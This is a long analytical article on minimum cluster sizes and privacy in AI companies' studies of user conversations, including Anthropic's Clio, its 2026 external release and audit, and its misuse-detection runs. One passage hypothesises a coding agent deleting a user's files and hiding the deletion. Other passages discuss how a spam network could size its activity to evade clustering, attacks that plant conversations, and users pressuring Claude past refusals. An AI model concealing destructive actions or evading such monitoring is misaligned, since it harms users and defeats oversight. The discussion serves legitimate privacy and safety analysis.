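Precision fell because noise could put an unrelated disease among a cluster's top keywords, so an attacker who found a disease there could no longer trust that it was correct. In another test, an attacker who knew five symptoms guessed correctly about 53% of the time without seeing any output. If the attacker also knew five symptoms in this test, reading Urania's output at ε = 25 was no better than guessing without it.

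An ε of 25 allows one conversation to change a probability by a factor of 72 billion, and an ε of 50 by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹, so either setting guarantees almost nothing. The protection at ε = 25 comes from how the noise happened to affect this attack, and a different attack might do better. Annamalai and colleagues chose such large values mainly for comparison with Clio's auditor, and they acknowledge that real deployments typically don't use them.

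They also left out Urania's noisy minimum and described clusters of any size. That does not change the formal guarantee, but the experiment tested only the private clustering and noisy keywords. Nobody has published the same test at an ε near 1.

### Protecting a conversation or a user

Urania's guarantee covers one conversation, and the attack on it assumed that each user had only one. For someone with several conversations, the limits on how much each can change the probability of a given output multiply. If ε is 1 and a user has 20 conversations about a divorce, together they can change that probability by a factor of up to e^20, or about 485 million. The Urania paper leaves protection for all of a user's conversations to future work.

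For protection per user, *Scalable Private Partition Selection via Adaptive Weighting* (2025) compares two datasets that differ by everything one user contributed. A noisy conversation minimum cannot meet this standard unless the operator limits how many conversations each user contributes or counts accounts instead, as an exact account minimum does.

The same account can appear in several clusters. If the operator limits each account to five clusters and splits ε and δ equally among them, the minimum at ε = 1 rises from 12 accounts to 63. Limiting each account to one cluster keeps the minimum at 12 but discards most of frequent users' activity. Someone with several accounts gets weaker protection.

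DP-SPIN limits each user's total weight across all themes and adds noise in proportion to that limit. With a limit of 1, the versions that added noise to every theme kept nearly all the weight of the ten largest themes in the Amazon and Yelp reviews. This is encouraging for common themes, but the result does not cover rare ones. Urania would need similar limits at every stage, because a frequent user can affect the cluster centres, sizes and keywords.

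Per-user protection also rules out finding the lone toxin maker from the earlier example. If nobody else has conversations on the subject, the chance of reporting a topic discovered from that user's conversations is at most δ.

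## The minimums operators publish and the reasons they give

Three AI companies have published exact minimums for studies of their own users without explaining how they chose the numbers, whereas a noisy minimum follows from a stated privacy level. OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used a minimum of 100 users for one part of its data. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) used a minimum of 10 users. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), the first paper of Anthropic's Economic Index, which tracks the use of Claude for work, required at least 15 conversations and 5 accounts. Microsoft's *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 500,000 health conversations but does not disclose a minimum.

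| Operator | Study and data | Unit counted | Minimum | What happens below it | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT use by occupation and education (2025) | Users | 100 | Users go into a broader category or one marked "suppressed" | Purpose only |
| Anthropic | Economic Index, occupational tasks (2025) | Conversations and accounts | 15 and 5 | The task counts as unused | Purpose only |
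| Anthropic | Clusters for outside researchers (2026) | Conversations and accounts | Not disclosed | Software drops or merges the cluster | Purpose only |
| Google | ATLAS, clusters and smaller breakdowns (2026) | Users | 10 | Software discards the cluster or blocks the breakdown | Purpose only |
| Microsoft | Copilot for Health (2026) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None |

For comparison, the US farm census withholds amounts from any cell with fewer than three farms, and the UK's statistics office has suppressed census counts below ten.

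These minimums are hard to rank because they count different things. A group of 12 users with one conversation each meets Google's minimum but not the Economic Index's, which requires 15 conversations, while a group of six users with 20 conversations between them meets only the Economic Index's. User counts also only approximate the number of people. Chatterji and colleagues identify users by their login details and expect somewhat more accounts than people.

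### What each minimum applies to

OpenAI required at least 100 users in every cell of output from the part of its study in which users would be easiest to identify. To compare how people in different occupations use ChatGPT, Chatterji and colleagues linked usage to public information about the jobs and education of about 130,000 users. Sweeney had identified the governor of Massachusetts in a similar way, by linking medical records to a voter list. The researchers therefore worked through a data clean room, a computing environment that runs only approved calculations and returns only totals. A committee of six co-authors had to approve every query that used the job data. The company's data partner then checked the code and approved it only if every cell would meet the 100-user minimum.

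In their example, 99 anaesthesiologists would be too few to appear as a group. The output would put them in a "suppressed" category or a broader one, such as medical professionals. An occupation must include about one in every 1,300 of the 130,000 users to appear under its own name.

The paper's text gives the threshold as 100 users, but a diagram caption gives it as 100 observations. One of the samples contains 1.58 million messages, about 12 per user, so 100 messages could come from about eight typical users. The rule is probably 100 users, since the detailed description and the summary both use that unit.

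Chatterji and colleagues state no separate minimum for their main sample of about 1.1 million messages, which software sorted into fixed categories. Most of the categories they report are large, and even games and role play, at 0.4% of messages, would have about 4,400. Combinations of categories can be much smaller. The classifiers separate work from other use and also sort messages into 24 topics, three kinds of request and 333 work activities. That allows nearly 48,000 combinations, with an average of 23 messages each. Annamalai and colleagues warn that someone could identify rare conversations from such detailed labels.

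Google applies its minimum of 10 users twice. Its software groups summaries of conversations into clusters and discards any cluster with fewer than 10 users. It then maps the remaining clusters to occupations and household activities. Any later breakdown, such as one by country and occupation, must also cover at least 10 users. Iscenko and colleagues call this "K-anonymization", though clusters of similar conversations do not meet Sweeney's definition of k-anonymity.

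A much higher minimum would not work with clusters as small as Google's. The final data has 550,407 clusters and 14.65 million interactions, an average of about 27 per cluster. Since every cluster has at least 10 interactions, at most 42% of them can have 50 or more. At most 18% can have 100 or more, so with OpenAI's minimum, Google would have had to discard or broaden at least four-fifths of its clusters. The low minimum is easier to defend because Google lets only a small team of researchers use the final data. The public sees mostly totals by occupation, activity, country and language.

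Microsoft's privacy safeguards are similar in other respects. Software removes names, contact details and other identifiers, and a language model then summarises each conversation without repeating the user's words. Costa-Gomes and colleagues also say they report all results "at an aggregate level", but that phrase sets no minimum size, since even two people form an aggregate. The published results describe large groups, listing only the five most common topics for each of six purposes. Even the fifth most common topic among requests for general health information accounts for about 13,000 conversations, far above any minimum in the table. Outsiders cannot tell what rule, if any, applies to the smaller groups that Microsoft's own researchers see.

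### How a minimum changes the findings

In the Economic Index, the minimum is part of the definition of AI use. Handa and colleagues matched one million Claude conversations to nearly 20,000 tasks in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what each occupation involves. A task counted as showing AI use only if it had at least 15 conversations from at least 5 accounts. By this definition, about 36% of occupations showed AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks, and about 4% in at least three-quarters.

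A task with 14 conversations therefore counts the same as a task with none. Suppose an occupation has 20 tasks, of which four easily meet the minimum and two each have 14 conversations from 14 accounts. By the published definition, the occupation uses AI for 20% of its tasks and is not among the 36% of occupations. With a conversation minimum of 10, the figure would be 30% and it would be included.

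The result also depends on sample size. By the same Poisson calculation as before, a task must occur in about 1 in 46,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of reaching 15 in a sample of one million. In a sample of two million, 1 in 91,000 would be enough. A larger study would therefore find more tasks in use, and more occupations above each cutoff, even if nobody had changed how they used Claude. To compare two editions fairly, a researcher would need samples of the same size or would have to raise the minimum in proportion.

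Tasks in uncommon occupations are the most likely to fall below the minimum. If the million conversations had been spread evenly, each task would have had about 50, but software development and writing accounted for nearly half of all use. Handa and colleagues saw physical therapists' tasks in research and patient education, but not in hands-on treatment or instruction for care at home. Claude plausibly plays little part in hands-on treatment, but a few therapists may well have asked for help with instructions for home exercises. Because of the minimum, readers can't tell a task with a few conversations from one with none.

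Google's findings are affected differently because its software applies the minimum to clusters before it assigns them to tasks. Suppose 60 people ask about repairing musical instruments, and the software divides them by instrument into eight clusters of seven or eight people. It discards all eight for being too small, so the task of repairing instruments appears to have no users. The Economic Index's rule would count all 60 people towards one task, which would easily meet the minimum. Iscenko and colleagues report no observed AI use in nearly a third of heavily physical occupations, and some of those may have had scattered users like these.

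This makes the two companies' figures hard to compare. Iscenko and colleagues found that 3% of occupations used AI for more than three-quarters of their tasks, close to Anthropic's 4%. But Google's sample was almost 15 times as large, its rule counted different units at a different stage, and its users were different people, so the agreement could be partly a coincidence.

Google's minimum also removes entire languages. Iscenko and colleagues counted 143 languages with enough users to report, and acknowledge that the minimum makes this an undercount. A language can be removed even if more than 10 people in the sample used it. For example, if 15 people wrote in a language but six of them asked about things in discarded clusters, only nine would remain. The missing languages probably have few speakers, since the remaining ones cover over 93% of the people whose first language is among the world's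 200 most spoken.

Google does not publish how many interactions its minimum removed, but the number is at least 346,000, or about 2.3% of the sample. Google sampled more than five million interactions from each of three products, over 15 million in all, and kept 14.65 million. That is a small loss for a study of the whole economy, but almost all of the lost interactions are about unusual subjects.

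Small countries can be missing for reasons unrelated to privacy. Google's country comparisons leave out countries with fewer than a million people. One map also omits countries where Gemini has a very small share of chatbot traffic, because small samples produce extreme results. A minimum large enough to prevent misleading percentages may not be large enough to protect users' privacy, or vice versa.

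### What would justify a particular number

The companies that publish minimums also explain their purpose. Handa and colleagues wanted each task to appear several times across different users. Iscenko and colleagues describe their minimum as a way to filter out personal information. At OpenAI, the minimum kept researchers from seeing narrowly defined categories, and Chatterji and colleagues aimed more generally to match or exceed the precedents set by earlier studies. These are good reasons to have a minimum, but they don't justify a particular number and would support 8 or 30 equally well. Ritchie found the same problem with the argument for a minimum of ten in official statistics.

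Anthropic has been more explicit about what its 2026 release to outside researchers should achieve. Its threat model uses three criteria from draft guidelines on anonymisation by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. The data should not isolate a record, meaning that no combination of attributes should be unique to one person. Nobody should be able to link the data to information held elsewhere about the same person, or use it to infer something specific and meaningful about an individual.

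Of the reasons operators give, preventing isolation comes closest to justifying a specific minimum, but that minimum is only two. If everything in a cluster's description is true of at least two people, no combination of attributes in it is unique to one person. A higher minimum helps when one person has several accounts or a reader can rule out some members, but no minimum is enough if the description includes a detail from a single conversation.

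A minimum does even less to show that a release meets the other two criteria, linkability and inference. Whether someone can link a description to a person depends on its wording and on what other information is available, such as a news report about the same accident. A large cluster does not prevent inference when every member shares the secret, as with the nursing students who failed a drug test. To show that a release meets these criteria, an operator has to examine the descriptions and counts as well as the minimum.

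Anthropic bases the attacker it plans for on the "motivated intruder" test from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office. The intruder is a competent person who wants to identify someone in the data and will use any public resource to do it. Anthropic assumes the intruder can search the web, news archives, social media, public records and other collections of chatbot conversations. It also assumes the intruder has the most capable AI models, which can compare thousands of descriptions with thousands of public profiles far faster than a person can.

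This test could provide evidence for a particular minimum if an operator prepared the same data with minimums of 5, 10, 25 and 50 accounts, gave each version to a separate team, and saw at what size the teams stopped identifying people. The companies' published accounts describe no such comparison. Testing a single release can show that its combination of safeguards kept the team from identifying people, but not whether a lower minimum would have worked as well.

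The results would also apply only to intruders who know as much as the testers. Anthropic limits outside information to what a member of the public could reasonably obtain. That seems to exclude the private knowledge of a neighbour in a driveway dispute, or of a classmate who knows that a student used an assistant to write her appeal. Yet acquaintances are probably the most likely to recognise someone in a small cluster. Annamalai and colleagues assume a better-informed attacker, who may have learned the target's symptoms from a friend.

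### Raising the minimum for sensitive topics

Anthropic considers a small group riskier when the subject is sensitive, and there is a simple way to turn this into a rule. Suppose a reader has a 1/n chance of correctly picking one person from a group of n, and a correct guess does an amount of harm s. The expected harm from a guess is then

s/n

To keep this constant, n must rise in proportion to s. If exposing someone's plan to leave their partner is 20 times as harmful as exposing their interest in swimming, and the minimum for a cluster about swimming is 5 accounts, then the minimum for a cluster about leaving a partner should be 100.

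The calculation works when one unknown member of the group has the sensitive trait. If every member wants to end a relationship, anyone who knows that a person is in the cluster also knows that the person wants this. A higher minimum then helps only if it forces the operator to merge the cluster into a broader one, such as general relationship advice.

Sensitivity also varies from person to person. Revealing an interest in swimming is harmless for most people, but not for someone who has told an insurer that a shoulder injury prevents them from swimming. An operator could ask a language model to rate each cluster's sensitivity and set its minimum accordingly, but the minimum would then depend on a model's judgement, as Clio's other safeguards do.

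An operator may urgently need to see conversations on a sensitive topic. Those about suicide, abuse or weapons would qualify for a high minimum, which would hide the rarer ones. The case for a higher minimum is therefore much stronger for published results than for restricted safety runs.

The published minimums do not vary with the topic. Google's filters remove health information from conversations before clustering, but its minimum of 10 is the same for medical questions as for hobbies. Microsoft studied only health conversations and discloses no minimum. OpenAI's minimum of 100 applies where links to outside records make people easier to identify, whatever they discussed.

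A simpler approach would be to set one minimum for a whole study. An operator who plans to study health or relationships knows that the results will be sensitive and can use a high minimum without having a model judge each cluster. This is less useful for a general study, which will include both sensitive topics such as divorce and ordinary ones such as swimming.

### Whether to keep the settings secret

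Anthropic has taken different positions on secrecy for different purposes. Tamkin and colleagues withheld Clio's exact numbers of clusters so that attackers could not work out how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed. The 2026 threat model assumes that an attacker knows everything about how the research method works, and Anthropic says it treats no part of the method or a study's configuration as secret.

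The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because the threat model covers only the privacy of data shared with outside researchers and explicitly excludes Anthropic's internal use of the system, which includes looking for misuse. A spammer who learns the number of clusters can hide better, but that does not expose any user's private information.

Suppose an operator samples 1% of traffic, giving 100,000 conversations, and a spam network expects 20 of its own in the sample. With 1,000 clusters, the average cluster has 100 conversations, and the network's 20 could easily be grouped into a larger cluster and go unnoticed. With 4,000 clusters, the average is 25, and 20 similar conversations would be much more likely to dominate a cluster and determine its name. A network that knows the number of clusters can adjust its activity accordingly.

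Knowing the minimums would help the network even more if the operator relied on ordinary runs to find it. With a minimum of 5 accounts, the network could use four and never form a qualifying cluster. With a minimum of 50 conversations and the same 1% sample, it could have about 3,900 conversations and face a 5% chance of being reported. But Anthropic switches the minimums off for restricted safety runs, so staying below them doesn't help the network there. For detecting misuse, keeping the number of clusters secret is therefore more important than keeping the minimums secret.

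Security researchers usually assume that attackers know how a system works, because a safeguard that depends on secret settings fails once someone leaks or guesses them. This principle goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 work on military codes. Annamalai and colleagues follow it by giving their attacker the minimum cluster size.

An operator can design for an attacker who knows the minimums without publishing them, and Anthropic gives no numbers for its 2026 studies. Readers can still estimate the conversation minimum, because Anthropic has released the clusters with their counts. The minimum cannot be higher than the smallest count, and with enough clusters the two are likely to be close. Readers cannot estimate the account minimum this way unless the operator also publishes the number of accounts in each cluster. Anthropic plans to raise its user minimums for future studies, so any estimate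 from the current release would soon be out of date.

Keeping the minimum secret makes the results harder for honest readers to interpret. A researcher who does not know the minimum cannot tell how common a topic missing from the results might be. The upper limit on its prevalence is more than seven times higher with a minimum of 100 than with one of 10.

Outside testing is also harder when operators publish little about their methods. Annamalai and colleagues attacked a copy of Clio partly because they considered it the only well-documented system of its kind. They say that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google haven't published enough detail about their systems, such as prompts, for a similar test. That is a little unfair to OpenAI, since Chatterji and colleagues published most of their classification prompts, but the tool that removes personal information before classification is internal. Clio's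 design has faced more criticism than the others' partly because Anthropic published enough for others to rebuild it.

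## The 2026 release to outside researchers and its privacy audit

In August 2026, Anthropic published clusters from real users' conversations, so anyone could examine what had passed its undisclosed minimum cluster sizes and other safeguards. The clusters came from a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies of how people use Claude. The groups were Stanford University's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford University's Human Information Processing Lab, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic believes these were the first public, independent studies by external researchers of an AI company's usage data.

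Each group received results from its own random sample of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford studied Claude.ai, while METR studied Claude Code, a tool in which Claude works as a programming agent. All the conversations came from people on Free, Pro and Max plans, and the Claude Code users had also agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. The researchers saw the clusters' names, descriptions, counts and breakdowns, but no conversations.

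### From a research question to a published cluster

The groups wrote their questions as facets and tried them on WildChat, where they could compare the answers with the conversations. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams then reviewed the final facets, and Anthropic ran them on its users' data. Its staff read every cluster before sharing the results.

In its trial, the Stanford group labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand for each facet and compared its labels with a Claude model's (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*). The labels agreed 56% of the time at first, and the researchers reworded the prompts until agreement on those conversations reached 100%. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because they tested the new wording on the same conversations they had used to improve it. Even with ten fresh conversations, a perfect score would be compatible with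 an error rate of up to about 26%.

The researchers then ran the facets on 10,000 WildChat conversations to see whether the answers varied enough to be useful. They added a sixth point to some of the five-point scales because they worried that the model would default to the middle. This trial could show that a facet sorted conversations into different groups, but not that it sorted them correctly.

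WildChat also contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic. Anthropic found that some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. Its own researchers deal with this by revising their questions over several weeks. The partners could not, because Anthropic would have had to repeat its privacy review for every new set of results. The safeguards therefore made the findings less reliable as well as less detailed. Anthropic removed one of Oxford's facets because it strongly suspected that a badly worded prompt had made the descriptions misleading.

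### What human review removed

Anthropic reports how many open-ended clusters its reviewers redacted or removed. Dividing the share of conversations by the share of clusters gives the average size of the affected clusters:

| Group | Clusters affected | Conversations affected | Size compared with the average cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% | 2.3 times |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% | 1.2 times |
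| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% | 1.6 times |

Oxford's figures exclude the facet that Anthropic removed. In all three studies, the affected clusters were larger than average, so a higher minimum cluster size would have been a poor substitute for this review.

The reviewers looked for problems with quality, privacy and safety. Some clusters described people breaking Anthropic's rules, and Anthropic shared the vast majority of these because it thinks the public should know about misuse. It withheld those that described how users got around its safeguards rather than what they were trying to do. Human review was therefore a second filter on evidence of misuse, after the minimum cluster sizes.

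Users' methods can be hard to separate from their aims. One cluster in the Stanford results, "Escalates pressure to bypass refusals", describes users who invoked urgency, emotional stakes or authority to get past Claude's refusals. This describes a method, though probably too generally to help anyone use it.

Shao and colleagues describe the filter differently, writing that Anthropic removed fewer than 5% of conversations for violating its usage policies. Anthropic says the remaining data contains most of the misuse that the clusters revealed, but a reader of Shao and colleagues could conclude that it contains none.

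Anthropic does not report how many clusters or conversations it withheld because of the minimums, or how many clusters it merged because they were too small. Outsiders therefore cannot use the pilot to measure the effect of the minimums, though they can measure the effect of the human review that followed.

Anthropic had more control over the data than over the research. Its contracts with the groups allowed it to review their work only for user privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. The groups could publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic, but its Societal Impacts team made the final decision about which clusters to share.

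### The audit by Imperial College London

Before publication, Anthropic asked the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the clusters. It gave the auditors its threat model, two weeks, and $1,000 in Claude credits, and offered more if they needed it. Anthropic reports that the auditors could not identify anyone or find any violation of the threat model.

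The release is small enough to search thoroughly. It has 2,077 rows of data, according to *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, an article on the website of the compliance company Captain Compliance. The auditors could have read about 200 rows per working day, and they had credits worth about 48 cents a row for having a model compare descriptions with public sources. Their failure is good evidence that the descriptions contain no names, unusual life stories or other details that an outsider could easily trace.

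The audit's result applies to all the safeguards together, including the staff review of every cluster. Anthropic found the pilot slow and labour-intensive, and is considering how to run more studies. The audit does not show whether the minimums and automated checks would be enough on their own if Anthropic relied more on software to review those studies.

An auditor also has difficulty confirming a correct guess. If the auditors had matched a description of a bankruptcy to a named shopkeeper, they would have had no conversation to check it against, and Anthropic says its own staff do not see conversations when they use the system for research. Organisers could count correct guesses in an audit with synthetic users, whose secrets they would know.

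Annamalai and colleagues argue that the audit does not rule out their planting attack, particularly by a researcher in the programme or a researcher's acquaintance, because the auditors had only the finished data. Anthropic's threat model treats malicious researchers and people who plant conversations as separate threats. A malicious researcher who planted conversations would already know the study's question, and so would not face one of the obstacles to planting that Anthropic cites.

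### The open-source project and the higher minimums

The auditors found one weakness. They linked a cluster to a popular open-source project with high confidence because the cluster's description included wording distinctive of that software.

This can happen when many unrelated people use the same tool with Claude. An agentic harness, for example, is software that gives a model instructions and lets it carry out tasks. If the harness includes the same instructions in every conversation, their wording can appear in many of the summaries. The model that describes the cluster bases its description on what most summaries have in common, which keeps out one user's details but makes it likely to repeat the tool's wording.

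Anthropic does not consider this a privacy violation, since knowing that some Claude users work with a popular project does not identify any of them. Anthropic states this position in the published threat model, which it updated after the audit. The passage refers to the auditors' discovery, so it cannot have been in the version they tested against, but the finding would not necessarily have counted as a violation under that version.

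A private tool would be more worrying. Suppose six people at a small firm use an unreleased program with Claude through their personal accounts. A cluster of their conversations could meet the illustrative minimums of 50 conversations and 5 accounts, and its description might reveal what the program does. Sampling makes this unlikely. If Anthropic sampled one conversation in a hundred, the six would need about 5,000 conversations to expect 50 in the sample, or about 60 per person per day over two weeks.

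Anthropic also considers such a case very unlikely. It still plans to raise its account minimums "substantially" in future studies, which it calls the most effective remedy. With a minimum of 200 accounts, the six colleagues could not form a cluster of their own, but the popular project could still appear because it has many users. Anthropic therefore also plans to make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive phrases, and to test future releases with the auditors' linking method.

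A higher account minimum can also raise the number of conversations a cluster needs. In a separate study by Anthropic, about 400,000 Claude Code sessions came from about 235,000 people, an average of 1.7 each. At that rate, a cluster that just met an account minimum of 100 would have about 170 sessions, so a conversation minimum of 50 would be mostly irrelevant.

Higher minimums would mainly affect the more specific facets. Stanford's results divide 19,447 conversations about high-stakes tasks into 61 clusters. With a minimum of 500 accounts per cluster, at most 38 clusters could qualify even if every conversation came from a different person, so Anthropic would have had to drop or merge at least 23 of them. Anthropic has not said how high the new minimums will be.

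### When narrowing a group counts as success

Under the threat model, an attack can succeed by narrowing a cluster to a small set of real, identifiable candidates, even if it doesn't identify one person. How small the set must be depends on the sensitivity of what the attacker learns.

This test concerns the number of people an attacker can name, which can be very different from the number of accounts in a cluster, to which a minimum applies. Suppose a cluster about appealing the loss of a harbour pilot's licence has 12 accounts, each belonging to a different pilot, and a public register names the only 20 pilots who lost their licences that year. Each person on the register has a 60% chance of being in the cluster. If the cluster had 19 accounts, the chance would be 95%. A larger cluster strengthens this inference because it includes more of a small population. By contrast, a cluster of 12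 swimmers would give an attacker millions of candidates and no useful list of names.

Random sampling makes the harbour example improbable, since a 1% sample would almost never include 12 people from the same group of 20. But the example shows why the threat model cannot use a minimum cluster size as its test. A reviewer has to ask how many people in the world fit the description and how many of them are named in public sources.

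Leaving the limit open also makes an audit harder to judge. If the auditors had narrowed a cluster about debt to 20 people, they and Anthropic could reasonably have disagreed about whether the auditors had succeeded. Agreeing on limits for different subjects before the audit would prevent that dispute, though someone would still have to decide how sensitive each subject is.

### What the researchers learned, and what the aggregates hid

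The Stanford group studied 249,834 conversations from 25 April to 9 May. Shao and colleagues found that people often brought important work to Claude, especially on legal and financial matters. The person led and Claude assisted in 72% of conversations. Nearly half contained friction, such as a misunderstanding or a wrong answer, but the friction often led to clarification or a better result.

The paper classifies 56% of tasks as at least "consequential", meaning that they affect other people, are hard to undo, or carry a high internal cost if they go wrong. This excludes the 34% of conversations that contained no task the model could assess. Anthropic writes that over half of Claude conversations involved consequential tasks, but the share of all conversations is about 37%.

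Shao and colleagues attribute limits on their work to aggregation in general, and none to the minimums specifically. Aggregation kept them from checking Claude's labels against the conversations and from studying how individual conversations developed. They expect some of the labels to be wrong.

The cluster sizes suggest that the minimums mattered less to the researchers than the number of clusters. Their facet for users' requests has 185 clusters, averaging about 1,350 conversations each. A behaviour that appeared in 100 conversations would make up about 7% of an average cluster, so the cluster would probably absorb and hide it. The high-stakes clusters are smaller, averaging about 320 conversations, because the researchers screened for high-stakes tasks first.

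The analysis can also miss parts of conversations that span multiple topics, which Anthropic estimates make up about 10% of Claude.ai conversations. Each conversation goes into a single cluster and receives a single description, so a brief request for help with a weapon could go unmentioned if it came after an hour of ordinary coding.

The minimums matter more when researchers combine facets. In a country with 2,000 conversations, a behaviour seen in 1% of them would appear about 20 times, too few to report under a minimum of 50. The Stanford results cover 153 countries, but Shao and colleagues compared only the 19 with at least 2,000 conversations. To get a useful sample for these comparisons, they required far more conversations than any conversation minimum an operator has published.

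Oxford and METR were still completing their papers when Anthropic announced their early results. The Oxford group studied how people seemed to feel while using Claude and found patterns of absorption, frustration and enjoyment that resembled those in a separate study of web browsing. People tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed. These links do not establish whether Claude's behaviour affected people's feelings or the reverse. Claude also judged both sides of each conversation, so its habits as a judge could have strengthened the links.

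METR studied how much time Claude Code saves by comparing Claude's estimate of how long a task would have taken without AI to the time it actually took. The 
study period included the release of a new model, and the early results suggest that newer models save significantly more time. METR also found that Claude's estimates correlated with known completion times from an earlier study of developers.

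Aggregates are good for measuring an average but little help in explaining it. METR could not open a session to see whether the agent had really finished the task, and it could not follow the same people from one model to the next. If skilled programmers switched to the new model first, the average saving could rise even if nobody became faster.

Access to transcripts allows checks that were not possible in the pilot, where METR had to trust the labels. For METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a researcher estimated people's working time from the messages they had typed. Because agents can start other agents with instructions that can look like a person's messages, the researcher inspected 100 messages from the most advanced user and found no obvious mistakes.

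METR's study was not designed to find dangerous behaviour by agents, and average time savings would not reveal it. Suppose agents deleted a user's files and hid the deletion in one session in 10,000. A sample of 250,000 would contain about 25 such sessions. Even if METR had written a facet for this behaviour and Claude had labelled every case correctly, a minimum of 50 conversations would have suppressed the count.

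### How a forced answer can exaggerate harm

Anthropic also warned its partners about the opposite error, in which clusters make harm look more common than it is. If researchers use a facet to ask Claude what it did wrong in each conversation, it will name a fault even when there was none. In Anthropic's hypothetical example, the facet is users' attitudes to running, and Claude might decide that someone who asked for book recommendations dislikes running because they prefer to sit still.

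The wording can make minor faults sound serious. Agreement with a user may be described as "uncritical sycophancy", and a correct answer without caveats as "overconfidence". Clio's published accuracy figures do not apply here, because Tamkin and colleagues measured accuracy on conversation topics and did not validate facets that judge Claude's behaviour or users' emotions.

A minimum cluster size does not correct this error and can make it more convincing. Suppose ten conversations contain dangerous medical advice, and a forced question leads Claude to put 60 harmless ones in the same cluster. The ten alone would fall below a minimum of 50, but the cluster of 70 passes. Readers then see a count seven times the true number and might assume the group is reliable because it met the minimum.

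Anthropic recommends giving every such facet an answer like "nothing notable", or screening conversations first. Stanford's facet for task importance included "not applicable", and Claude chose it for about 85,000 conversations. Without that option, Claude would have had to invent a level of importance for each. To measure how common a behaviour is, Anthropic advises researchers to use a classifier with fixed categories, and to use the open-ended clusters only to understand what each category contains.

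## Dangerous behaviour found and missed in reported cases

Fixed categories miss dangers nobody has anticipated. Rare dangers are also missed in ordinary runs of Clio, and Tamkin and colleagues warn that the system is no use for finding "a single example of extreme misuse". Anthropic therefore runs Clio without the minimum cluster sizes when it is looking for people who break its rules.

### What a restricted safety run changes

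For a restricted safety run, Anthropic turns off both the minimum cluster sizes and the auditor. Unlike analysts in an ordinary run, staff can also link the results to accounts. A safety run could therefore reveal the lone toxin maker's cluster and let staff identify the account.

Safety runs also cover more of Claude's traffic than the findings in the Clio paper, which come from Claude.ai's Free and Pro plans. For these runs, Anthropic adds some traffic from its API, the interface that other companies' software uses to reach Claude. Anthropic leaves out certain accounts, such as those of trusted organisations with agreements that it will not keep their data.

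Only a few authorised staff can see the results. If a cluster looks suspicious, designated members of Anthropic's Trust and Safety team can read the flagged conversations in a secure environment. According to Tamkin and colleagues, Anthropic limits this kind of review to people who need it to enforce its rules.

As of 2024, Anthropic also did not let software ban anyone based on a cluster alone. About 3% of the conversations in a Clio cluster may not belong there, so such bans would sometimes affect people who had done nothing wrong.

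Clio also seems to sort harmful conversations less accurately than ordinary ones. Tamkin and colleagues tested it on synthetic conversations whose topics they knew. It was 94% accurate on ordinary topics and 84% accurate on concerning ones, such as illegal drug manufacturing. They attribute part of the gap to Claude's evasiveness about such subjects and part to the test data, which was of lower quality and had overlapping categories. The concerning topics averaged about 1,080 conversations each, so the test does not show how Clio would handle a topic with only five.

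Switching off the minimums lets staff see how many conversations in a large cluster scored 5 for concern, no matter how few accounts wrote them. It does not separate out the conversations that were absorbed into the cluster.

### Networks of unremarkable conversations

The abuse Clio is known to have found involved large amounts of activity. In late September 2024, it revealed a large cluster in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were automated and coordinated to produce spam, and removed them.

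Another large cluster contained sexually explicit role-play from many accounts that all used the same complicated prompt. Anthropic prohibits such content but generally doesn't remove an account for one violation. It removed these accounts because they were acting together. In a third case, Clio revealed heavy traffic from several accounts that were reselling access to Claude without permission.

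Tamkin and colleagues do not report how many accounts were involved in each of these cases. The spam and role-play clusters were large and came from many accounts, so they would probably have met ordinary minimums. The resale case is less certain, because "several" accounts could be fewer than the minimum number required.

Even if the spam cluster had appeared in an ordinary run, an analyst might not have recognised it as abuse, because a name such as "Generate keywords for search engine optimization" would describe many marketers' requests equally well. Staff confirmed the abuse by looking at the accounts. The link to accounts probably mattered more here than the absence of minimum cluster sizes.

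Several of these networks varied their wording enough that a search for matching text would have missed them, but clustering by meaning still grouped their requests together because they meant much the same thing.

A large operation can still look harmless in aggregate. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps and used Claude to play many of the people on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people, who had to pay to keep talking. The service was advertised as fully human.

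There would easily be enough of these conversations to meet any published minimum number of conversations per cluster. But the instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and no exchange showed the deception or the charges. The cluster name "Role-play as a romantic partner" would have been accurate, but an analyst would have learned nothing about the fraud from it. Anthropic does not credit clustering with the discovery, and notes that its general checks for abusive accounts often disrupt accounts of this kind.

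Anthropic has also used Clio when it expected new risks but did not know what they would be. In October 2024, it released a model that could operate a computer. It then ran Clio on conversations in which Claude used this ability, refined its safety measures and acted against some accounts. Before the 2024 US elections, it clustered conversations related to American politics. Staff investigated suspicious clusters with further runs and some manual review. Most of the election-related activity they removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which Anthropic's rules did not allow.

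None of these published successes is a rare, severe case. Tamkin and colleagues present them only as examples, so this could reflect either what Clio detects well or what Anthropic chose to disclose.

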